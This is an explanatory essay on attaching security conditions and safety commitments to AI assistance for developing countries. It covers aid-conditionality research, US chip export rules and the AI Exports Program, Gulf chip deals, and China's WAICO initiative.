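# Conditioning AI assistance to developing countries on safety and security commitments

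## What is offered, what is asked, and what counts as a condition

In conditional AI assistance, one country supplies another with the means to build or use artificial intelligence and attaches duties to the supply. This has become a practical matter because few countries make advanced AI chips or train the most capable models, while many want both. A ministry planning a national data centre, for example, may need chips that no domestic firm makes, credit to pay for them, a model that works in the country's languages, and training for the engineers who will run the site. In return, the supplier can require it to keep the chips away from certain third parties, admit inspectors, test models before public agencies rely on them, and report serious incidents to other governments. Whether such terms have lasting effects is an open question, and the answer depends largely on which of these duties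 the supplier cares about.

"AI assistance" covers compute (the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems), models, finance, training and technical help that one state or its firms supply to build another country's AI capacity. The terms can range from a grant to a sale at full price. What the recipient keeps depends on the form of assistance. Officials can count the chips in a local data centre, whereas rented access to a data centre abroad leaves nothing in the country, and the supplier can end it at short notice. A supplier may provide a model only as a service over the internet, or may hand over its weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. People who receive training keep the skills they gain. Finance may be a grant, a loan, an equity stake or a guarantee to a private lender.

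American policy now favours exporting AI in bundles. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, a White House fact sheet on a July 2025 executive order, describes "full-stack" packages of hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity measures and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. China offers AI through loans, equipment sales and training, and since July 2026 also through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

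### Commerce with state backing

Most of this falls outside the official definition of aid. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, counts a flow as official development assistance only if a public body provides it, its main purpose is the economic development and welfare of a developing country, and its terms are more generous than the market's. The American packages are sales by private firms. Under the American AI Exports Program, which promotes these sales, a group of companies must explain how its offer would advance US national interests in the target market, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. State support goes first to the sellers. The U.S. Department of Commerce offered them priority in export licence reviews, preferred access to federal credit and direct advocacy with foreign governments in *Department of Commerce Announces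 New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). By November 2026 the programme had a new name and 33 consortia, as Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Much Chinese state lending also falls outside the OECD's definition, but because its interest rates are too close to commercial ones.

The research on aid is still relevant, mainly because its classic case, lending by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), involves loans that must be repaid, not gifts. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011) treats the IMF's conditions partly as a way to monitor a borrower and secure repayment. This motive matters much less to ordinary aid donors, who gave mostly grants in 2005–2009 and only about 20 percent of their money as repayable loans. The paper nonetheless discusses IMF loans and aid grants together, because in both cases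 the recipient may agree to a reform, take the money, and then lose interest.

That difficulty also applies to a sale. Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, argued that a government has little incentive to maintain a reform it does not want once the aid has arrived, and normally does not need aid to carry out a reform it does want. He added that lenders have a reason not to enforce their own conditions, since enforcement makes repayment less likely. An exporter hoping for a second order, or a state bank that has guaranteed the first, would seem to have much the same reason not to enforce conditions.

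The analogy is weaker in two places. First, a buyer who pays full price gains less from the deal than a country that receives a grant, so it has less reason to make promises in return. The supplier's leverage comes from offering what the market does not readily provide, such as scarce chips, cheap credit or a quick licence. Second, the supplier still has leverage after delivery because it can withhold the updates, support and eventual replacements that AI systems need, whereas a lender cannot recall money already spent.

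### Security conditions and safety commitments

The duties in the opening example are of two kinds, which public discussion tends to merge. A security condition requires the recipient to protect what the supplier has provided. It might ban diversion, which means passing controlled chips, or access to them, to a party the supplier has barred. It might also require the recipient to guard a data centre against intruders who could copy a model's weights. A safety commitment is a recipient's promise to limit the risks of AI itself. A government might agree to test models for dangerous behaviour before hospitals or ministries use them, or to report serious AI incidents to other governments.

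A rough way to tell a security condition from a safety commitment is to imagine that the recipient returns all the supplied equipment. The security condition would have nothing left to protect, but the safety commitment would still apply because it covers AI in the country whoever made it. Some duties serve both purposes. Guarding weights protects the developer's property and also keeps a capable model from people who would strip out its safeguards. But if a supplier imposes a duty to protect property, it will design the duty for that purpose, and the duty may well lapse when the model loses its commercial value, even if the model can still do harm.

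The American selection criteria show how far security conditions can go without safety conditions. According to Mondaq, they include a "national security posture" covering export control, end use (who will use the goods and for what) and cybersecurity, and a separate criterion on cybersecurity architecture and alignment with standards. These duties fall on the selling consortium, which would have to pass them on to its customer by contract. Nothing in the list requires the importing government to test models or report incidents. Alignment with standards might bring in some safety practices, and the White House lists promoting US "governance models" among the policy's aims, but a vendor's compliance with a standard is not a commitment by the importing government.

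A supplier has understandable reasons to set security conditions and stop there. If a rival obtains the chips, the supplier bears the loss. If a foreign ministry deploys a badly tested model, most of the harm falls on that ministry's citizens, and any wider benefit from better testing goes equally to all countries, including those that didn't ask for it. Security conditions also fit into export-control law, which already has licences, officials and penalties, whereas a safety commitment needs agreement on what counts as an adequate test or a reportable incident. Asking for more can also lose the sale, especially where the buyer could choose a rival's technology. According to Mondaq, the US programme looks most favourably on proposals for such markets, where American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and that of a "country of concern", at present China.

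### What makes assistance conditional

Every transfer has terms of some sort, so "conditionality" needs a narrower definition. In *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality*, a review of two decades of research, Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza (2023) call aid conditional if the recipient must respect at least one explicit condition to get it. They concede that the line can blur, for instance when a donor quietly favours its geopolitical friends. The line is similarly blurred in the American programme, because the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that approved technology can go to "trusted foreign buyers" without defining trust. Under the review's definition, a published standard of trustworthiness would be a condition and an official's unstated sense of who is friendly would not, although the country that goes without chips may see little difference.

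Their review also cites Bourguignon and Gunning's view that conditionality presupposes that the two parties have different objectives. If their objectives were the same, the supplier would have no need to attach conditions. However, the disagreement may be within the recipient's own government. Dornan's interviews in small island states, which Guillaumont and colleagues cite, found that some governments accepted conditions for reforms they already favoured but considered politically risky, because they could then blame the donor. Similarly, an AI regulator who wants mandatory incident reports but cannot get the ministry of industry to agree might welcome a foreign supplier who insisted on them.

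A donor can require a government either to adopt a measure, such as a law that obliges data centres to identify their customers, or to achieve a result, such as inspectors finding every imported chip where it should be. The European Commission has favoured conditions on results in its aid because they leave the recipient free to choose its means. But both sides must then separate the government's performance from luck, since a clean inspection may be due to good controls or to nobody having tried to smuggle anything that year.

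The more consequential choice is when the supplier judges the recipient. Under promise-based conditionality, the two sides negotiate a list of changes and the supplier commits support, usually in instalments, which stops if the recipient breaks its word. Collier describes policy change as what governments gave in return for aid. Under selectivity, the supplier gives only to countries that already meet a standard, as the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency founded in 2004, does. Rose and Wiebe (2015) report in *Focus on Policy Performance* that American officials have defended this approach as a reward for good policy, an incentive for countries that do not yet qualify, and a way to make projects work better. For AI, selectivity might mean shipping chips only to countries whose export controls already work.

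Real programmes mix the two. The World Bank considers the quality of a country's policies when it allocates money, then often attaches reform conditions to the payments. The MCC can suspend a country after selecting it.

What would count as success? Gunning (2001), in *Rethinking Aid*, distinguished four outcomes when a donor tries to buy a reform:

1. The government does not adopt it.
2. The government adopts it, but would have done so without the aid.
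3. The government adopts it because of the aid and later reverses it.
4. The government adopts it because of the aid and keeps it.

Only the fourth outcome is a real success for conditionality. It is hard to identify because a statistical link between aid and reform cannot convincingly distinguish it from the second. Case studies can do better, but Gunning warned that donors have reason to exaggerate their influence and governments have reason to play it down.

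### The trouble with "ex ante" and "ex post"

Writers on aid use the labels "ex ante" and "ex post" in opposite senses. Gunning calls aid for promised reform "ex ante conditionality" and selectivity "ex post conditionality". Öhler and colleagues likewise describe MCC grants as "ex post rewards", but they note that economists of the public choice school, who study political decisions as self-interested ones, use the terms differently when they write about the IMF. Guillaumont and colleagues adopt yet another version, Koch's, from the literature on the European Union.

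| Usage | "Ex ante" | "Ex post" |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning | Aid in return for promised reform | Selectivity |
| Öhler and colleagues | Aid in return for promised reform | Reward for proven achievement |
| Public choice writing on the IMF | Standards that a country meets before it asks for a loan | Terms that it negotiates after asking |
| Koch | Preconditions for starting to cooperate | Conditions during cooperation |

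Gunning and Koch disagree about which event "ex ante" and "ex post" are measured from. Gunning measures from the reform, so aid that a donor pays on a promise of reform is "ex ante". Koch measures from the start of the relationship, so a standard that a country must meet in order to enter is "ex ante". The MCC's selection of countries is therefore ex ante in Koch's usage and ex post in Gunning's. *Country Ownership of Reform Programmes and the Implications for Conditionality*, a paper on the website of the UN's trade and development body, uses the phrase "ex ante selectivity", which would make little sense in Gunning's usage.

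Gunning and Koch use "ex ante conditionality" to mean different things, so the same claim can be read in two ways. In Gunning's sense, "ex ante conditionality has failed" is a widely held finding about promises. A reader using Koch's definition would take it to mean that selectivity has failed, when selectivity is the reform many critics of promises wanted. Collier, Guillaumont, Guillaumont and Gunning (1997), for example, proposed basing aid on a retrospective assessment of a few major outcomes such as growth. The terms "promise-based conditionality" and "selectivity" avoid the confusion.

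### Which AI risks a recipient can affect

Most developing countries have no frontier AI developers, that is, firms that train models at the edge of current capability. A promise by such a country's government to restrain its frontier developers would require no action and change nothing, so it falls under Gunning's second outcome. A condition is worth negotiating only where the recipient can affect the risk, which it can do in at least four areas.

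The most obvious concern is diversion. A trading company can order servers for a local project and resell them abroad, or the servers can stay where they are while a barred firm rents time on them through a front company. The supplier's officials cannot enter a warehouse in another country on their own authority, so they depend heavily on the recipient, which has the customs records, the company register and the right of entry.

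Theft of model weights is a risk only where the weights are stored. A country that uses a model over the internet holds passwords that could be stolen, but not the weights. If an assistance package places the model in a local data centre, the host government influences how staff are vetted, how the site is physically protected and how its own intelligence services behave. The intelligence services are a difficulty because the government that signed the agreement may be the most likely to steal the weights.

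A country without frontier developers can directly affect frontier development only by hosting compute for others. A state with cheap power may house far more chips than its own firms could use and rent them to foreign companies, some of which may have come to escape stricter rules at home. The host could require data centres to identify their customers and to notify it of very large training runs. These requirements would serve partly as security conditions, since they expose barred users, and partly as safety commitments. Their importance depends on scale, because a small cluster that runs a health ministry's chatbot will not train a frontier model. It may still be worth agreeing on the rules early, before the operators are rich enough to lobby against them. Guillaumont and colleagues list a similar purpose among the older uses of conditionality, which is to hold a government to a policy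 that it or its successors might otherwise abolish.

Misuse on the recipient's territory includes fraud, cyberattacks and other harm that people do with AI systems, wherever the systems came from. Local police and regulators are usually better placed than a foreign supplier to notice misuse and act on it, and to find out how a model fails in local languages or in a local clinic, which a developer abroad may never have tested. Safety commitments in this area have the most to offer a country that only uses AI. But they are also the least reliable if the government itself misuses the system, for example to track its critics, because it would have to enforce the commitment against itself.

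## US AI exports and the conditions attached to them

American firms design most of the advanced chips that other countries want to buy, so US export policy determines much of what a developing country can get and on what terms. The terms have changed three times in less than two years. In January 2025 the US government offered chips to most of the world under quotas, which a government or company could raise by accepting security conditions. It dropped that offer in May 2025, before anyone had to comply, and turned to promoting American AI abroad. In November 2026 it brought back licence requirements for five countries where it feared buyers were passing chips on to China.

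### The diffusion rule as a tiered offer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The framework, commonly called the "diffusion rule", divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Australia and the United Kingdom, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. The middle group contained all other countries, so India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were grouped with every developing country not under an embargo. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed for companies in this middle group, compares the system to Allied rationing in the First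 World War.

For the middle group, BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached a cap and refuse them after that. It measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The default cap was 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq (2025). That is roughly 49,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using a conversion rate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

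Buyers could get chips within or beyond the cap in several ways. The figures for small orders and for American and allied operators come from Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

| Route | Who took on the main duty | What it required | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Exporter | Staying under an annual limit | Up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, without a licence |
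| Ordinary licence | Exporter | A licence application | A share of the national cap |
| Government commitment | Host government | Security commitments to the United States | A higher national cap |
| National validated end user | Data-centre company from any country not under embargo | Certified security and export controls | The company's own allowance, outside the national cap |
| Universal validated end user | American or allied data-centre company | The same, with 75 percent of its chips kept in the US and allied countries and at most 7 percent in any one other country | One authorisation to build almost anywhere |

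A small order came to about 1,700 H100s at the same conversion rate, so the rule would rarely have affected a university or health ministry. It mattered to governments that wanted large data centres, and they had much to gain from certification. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that a company with national status could install more than six times the amount otherwise allowed to its whole country.

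The conditions for certification were also demanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed requirements on ownership, AI-specific cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. It also required companies to secure chips and data to FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. A certified company also had to follow American rules on outbound investment and technology supply chains. Hughes Hubbard & Reed described this as voluntary submission to US jurisdiction in return for access. A firm that did business in China could have to give up customers as well as improve its security.

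Under the rule, a company would also need a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, starting with models trained using at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS left out models whose weights anyone could download, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in its summary.

The firm's summary uses the phrase "safety and security mitigations", but the duties it describes are security conditions. BIS had harmful uses of AI in mind, including cyberattacks and human rights violations, and its method was to control who held the chips and weights. A government in the middle group could have qualified for a higher cap without testing models or reporting incidents.

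Still, the rule offered more compute to any eligible government that would make commitments, and such published offers are rare in American policy. A data-centre authorisation that BIS created in October 2024 had already moved in this direction by requiring the host country to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it, so nobody found out whether governments would have taken up the offer. In guidance issued at the same time, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to American ones, "risks violating" American export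 law wherever the user is.

From then on, BIS enforced its licence requirement for advanced chips only for certain countries, mainly embargoed states and much of the Middle East, and for companies based in embargoed countries or owned by parties there. Brazil and Malaysia, whose imports the diffusion rule would have capped, could import the chips without a licence.

### The American AI Exports Program

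The Trump administration's replacement was a campaign to sell American AI abroad. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which required the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. In October, the department's trade-promotion arm, the International Trade Administration (2025), asked the public how the programme should work. Companies could apply from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

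Applicants had to form a "pre-set" consortium, a standing group of companies able to supply all five layers of a full-stack package, from hardware to applications. For example, Salesforce's successful package runs on the company's own cloud architecture, manages data with Informatica software, and uses models from Salesforce and other developers to run AI agents, according to Stan.

Each consortium needed a lead company, called the anchor member. Foreign firms could join unless they were based in China or under Chinese ownership or control. A consortium would normally pass the programme's test of American content if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, was of US origin. Each proposal had to name target markets, set out a business model and list the federal support the consortium wanted, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call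 for Proposals* (2026).

Officials first checked that a proposal was complete, then consulted the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The Commerce Secretary made the final choice. According to Mondaq, besides the criteria on national security posture and cybersecurity, he considered whether a proposal met the programme's rules and could advance the goals of the executive order. None of these criteria covers a package's effect on the buyer's country.

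Industry submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the 33 winning consortia. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, anchor all 33, and several lead more than one. Selection brings government support but not an export contract, according to the Free Press Journal.

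That support starts with American commercial diplomats, who will present the packages to foreign governments and companies as a "menu". The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, is one likely source of the promised federal credit. It launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026 (Pillsbury, 2026).

On 30 November the department was due to open a second route, for "on-demand" consortia that form around one foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal needs. This could suit poorer countries better. For example, a government that already rents computing power may want only a speech-recognition system for its farmers and help running it, but no consortium could apply under the first route with an offer that small.

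### What the buyer has to promise

The programme's published terms do not require a foreign government that buys one of these packages to make any commitments about the risks of AI. If the seller's contract or an export licence imposes obligations on the buyer, they are likely to be security conditions.

The required security layer might have provided some protection against AI risks too, for example through software that detects attempts to misuse a model. But buyers do not have to take every layer, according to Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, a critique from spring 2026. A ministry short of money could apparently buy the application without the security measures meant to monitor it.

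US policy also discourages some of the regulation a government would use to keep a safety commitment. Executive Order 14320 directs the Secretary of State to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulatory environments and to analyse foreign regulations that may make American products less competitive. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, said that too many international efforts to govern AI had favoured "burdensome regulations".

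Neither document opposes every rule on AI. A requirement to report serious incidents might cause no dispute. But if a developing country made foreign vendors test their models in local languages before a public hospital could use them, an American package would cost more, and American diplomats have instructions to look for such costs. Their department would therefore find it awkward to demand mandatory testing as a condition of supply, and any safety commitment would first have to satisfy trade officials.

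### The chip rule of November 2026

On the day it named the consortia, the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50). The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. BIS wanted to close a gap in its controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but not from renting time on them in data centres in other countries.

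Accounts differ on which data centres the rule covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the new restrictions apply to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes wider wording, under which an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule the same way.

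Whether the rule applies therefore depends on the customer's nationality. A data centre in Kenya would come under the rule if it rented enough capacity to a Chinese firm. The threshold is about 750 H100s, well within the size of a commercial site, and operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites. They also cannot avoid the rule by using a middleman, because it covers any third-country customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. BIS exempted computing used only to recommend products or content, as on shopping and social media sites.

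A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use the data centre. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. However, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia with only these reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licensing decision in Washington. This is a disadvantage for a government that wants its own firms to run its data centres, and it can do little to remove it by guarding the chips more carefully.

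Most of the legal duties fall on companies. The exporter must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. It must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need permission. The data centre's operator must do the checking. If the operator refuses to share enough information, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Operators that already serve Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of service that triggers the licence requirement.

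The rule gives foreign governments reasons to enforce export controls, although they sign no agreement. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures such as import restrictions against them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

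This resembles selectivity, since a country with better controls can expect easier access. But BIS has not published what level of performance would get a country off the list, so a finance minister in Jakarta deciding whether to pay for fifty more customs inspectors cannot know how much they would improve Indonesia's access. The diffusion rule had at least offered governments a higher cap in return for commitments.

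In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. American pressure may have contributed, though Malaysia has its own reasons to ask, since its electricity grid must supply the data centres.

The customer checks could incidentally help AI safety by revealing who is planning a very large training run. But BIS requires the operator to look for ownership and control by embargoed countries, and a customer without such ties could train a dangerous model there without breaching this rule. When BIS rescinded the diffusion rule, it also gave up its control on exporting model weights and the 2024 authorisation that had called for assurances from host governments.

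### Chips for the Gulf states

The closest test of trading access for commitments is in the Persian Gulf, where the United States negotiated with individual buyers. The first case was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had used Chinese equipment. In December 2023, its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its relations with American partners. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. In a binding agreement, the companies also gave the American and UAE governments assurances about "secure, trusted, and responsible" AI.

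The word "responsible" brings this agreement closer to a safety commitment than anything in the later chip rules. But companies made the commitment, and it covered their own conduct without obliging the UAE to regulate anyone else's AI. Microsoft described the assurances so generally that an outsider could hardly tell whether the companies had kept them. The promise about Chinese hardware was easier to verify, and American officials cared about it most.

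The governments of the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These limits do not show how many chips arrived.

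In July 2026 a new BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allowed UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies to import advanced chips without a licence. The list contains two UAE companies and eight American ones, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Other UAE companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the list, and BIS will judge their requests partly on their compliance record.

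The UAE had made two main promises. The first was to run effective export controls, so that nobody could use its ports and free zones to pass American technology on to barred buyers. The second was to match investment in its own data centres with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States, which is closer to a payment and involves no security or safety commitment.

BIS found that the UAE had become a regional leader in controlling strategic trade. BIS also has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities to monitor shipments, which is more checking than most recipients would face. However, BIS had already decided to reward the UAE when it published the assessment. The assessment also gave no figures for inspections or diversions discovered, so it provides little evidence of whether the controls work.

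It is also unclear how much the commitments helped the UAE get access to the chips. BIS gave many other reasons for granting it, including cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help in a recent American military operation and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. An ally with these assets might have got the chips even with weaker export controls, and excellent controls alone might not have been enough. Gunning's difficulty in telling whether aid caused a reform or the reform would have happened anyway also applies here, because the commitments may not have depended on the chips.

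The two UAE companies also face an unusual condition: they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approved status. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) describes their authorisation as expiring on that date unless BIS acts. The United States therefore trusts the UAE's government and American companies operating there, but trusts the country's own AI firms only provisionally.

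Few developing countries could make the same bargain. The UAE and Saudi Arabia pay for their own chips, and the UAE could also offer the United States capital and military cooperation. It had traded a commitment for American technology before, when it gave up uranium enrichment to obtain nuclear cooperation. A government that needs a loan to buy a few hundred chips can't also fund a matching data centre in Texas. It could still offer inspections, customs records and incident reports, but the Gulf agreements show little about what the United States would give in return for those alone, because it never had to decide.

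### Whether the deals needed the support

Critics doubt that the exports programme changes what countries buy. The Just Security article accepts the aim of winning markets before Chinese suppliers secure them, but argues that the programme was on course to claim credit for deals that American firms would have made anyway. The first project marketed under it was an AI data centre in South Korea, a close ally that has an advanced technology industry, already uses American suppliers and so needed little persuading to buy from them.

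The article traces the problem to the selection process. The Commerce Department named no priority countries, explained its four criteria in fewer than 70 words and never defined the "national interest" that proposals had to serve. It asked companies what support they wanted but not what was stopping the deal. The article recommends that officials look for the specific obstacle, such as a foreign regulation or a lack of finance, and judge whether American help would remove it.

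The administration justifies the programme on wider grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would strengthen economic and national security and deepen ties with allies. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, spoke of well-paid American jobs and a global infrastructure built on American "technology, standards, and values". On this view, a sale to South Korea is useful because it adds to the number of countries that use American systems. This is a reason to export AI, but it doesn't explain why the government should subsidise a sale that would have happened anyway.

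A better answer to the critics is that the programme prefers markets where buyers might choose Chinese technology. Consortia had to identify their foreign competitors in each target market, which partly meets the test that the critics want. But applicants write the case themselves, and every exporter can find a Chinese competitor somewhere. The critique also appeared before the department chose the 33 consortia, and the programme can't be judged fairly until there are contracts to examine.

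If the critics are right, the programme has little to bargain with. A buyer who could have bought the same package from the same company at the same price gains nothing from Washington's support, so has no reason to accept conditions in return. A supplier has more leverage when the deal would otherwise fail. But the critique warns that these deals are also the most likely to produce data centres that have no business case once the subsidy ends. If the data centres then sit idle, the safety commitments attached to them would protect nobody.

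Conditions are also hard to impose in contested markets. The American offer may change the buyer's decision there, but the buyer can turn instead to China, whose state-backed offers the programme exists to beat. Even the critics, who want a more demanding programme, propose only security conditions. They would make federal support depend on customer checks, cybersecurity and measures against chip smuggling, but not on addressing the risks of AI itself.

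### Buyers' fear of being cut off

Many governments that want American AI worry about depending on it. The Just Security article cites France's decision to host its national health data on Microsoft's cloud. The decision caused years of political argument over possible access by the US government, and France eventually switched to a French provider. France is a rich ally, but a poorer country that had trained its staff on one company's software and stored its hospital records with that company might not be able to afford to switch.

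The administration is aware of the concern. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, described the American offer as a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", and buyers can take single layers from different vendors. Control over their data and a choice of vendors may help buyers, but neither protects them from a change in American export law, which applies to every American vendor.

US export-control law now applies to data centres that are already running. Under the November rule, chips that an operator bought legally can require a new authorisation if it later rents them to certain customers. In June 2026 the US government also issued an export-control directive on the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, so a ministry that rents a model over the internet has to take the US government into account as much as one that owns a data centre.

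The power to cut a buyer off also gives the supplier its leverage after delivery, but the threat encourages compliance only if the buyer believes that complying will keep supplies coming. US policy since January 2025 has given buyers limited reason to believe this. Malaysia began that year facing a cap, was free of it by May, and needed licences again by November 2026. BIS made the last change without prior public notice or comment, but invited comments afterwards.

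A government in the middle group that took the diffusion rule seriously in January 2025 might have hired inspectors, drafted an export-control law and opened talks on a higher cap, all of which would have been politically difficult. Four months later the United States had abandoned the cap, and a neighbour that had done nothing could buy the same chips on the same terms. The first government's new inspectors might have helped it once BIS began to weigh export controls in licence decisions in November 2026, but nobody could have promised that in advance. After this experience, the government would probably want to receive chips before it passed another law.

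## China's AI offers and what they ask in return

China's government presents its AI offers to developing countries as cooperation among equals, and contrasts them with American restrictions. The main offers date from July 2026, when 29 countries founded WAICO in Shanghai and President Xi Jinping promised training, a weather-warning system and regional centres. Public accounts of these offers contain almost no explicit conditions, either to protect Chinese technology or to limit the risks of AI. They also contain no promise of chips, which a government would need most if it had lost access to American ones.

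### From an action plan to an organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. The plan's thirteen points included cooperation on AI safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026). Li also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that any willing government could join and that the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* (Outlook Business).

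China had already gathered support at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia co-chair the group of eighty countries and UN bodies that put it forward.

WAICO's founders, including Russia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, signed its agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more states, among them Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38, according to Клерк.ру's report on Russia's acceptance of the agreement in November, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

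None of WAICO's founders belongs to the G7 or the European Union. China has since invited the European Commission and, through its ambassador in Washington, the United States to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The Commission had already signed the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that analysts regard as WAICO's rival. China evidently does not require governments to choose between the two before they join.

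The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also offered 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). China will also set up AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to Caixin Global. The same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, published an eight-point Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) treats the plan as the new body's agenda.

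When Xi spoke, China had only part of this in place. It had run workshops and seminars for officials from developing countries and opened AI centres with Laos and with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies and one of the six groups on Xi's list. The rest was still only promised, and the training programme will run until 2031.

The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 signatories if nobody else took part. That could help a small country's AI regulator considerably, since it might employ fewer than 27 people, but it would not produce enough engineers for a national data-centre industry. The pledge's value also depends on what counts as a place, which could be a two-week seminar or a master's degree. The weather tool will be easier to judge, by whether a country receives usable flood warnings.

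### What WAICO's members take on

The founding agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to keeping AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Russian government, cited in Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, described WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, helping different systems work together and encouraging open-source development. Клерк.ру adds that WAICO will help members coordinate their national strategies.

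Members' definite duties concern funding and withdrawal. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that members make annual contributions to the budget, which Article 9 governs. Under Article 17, a member must give at least a year's written notice to withdraw and remains liable for what it owes. These terms are normal for an international organisation.

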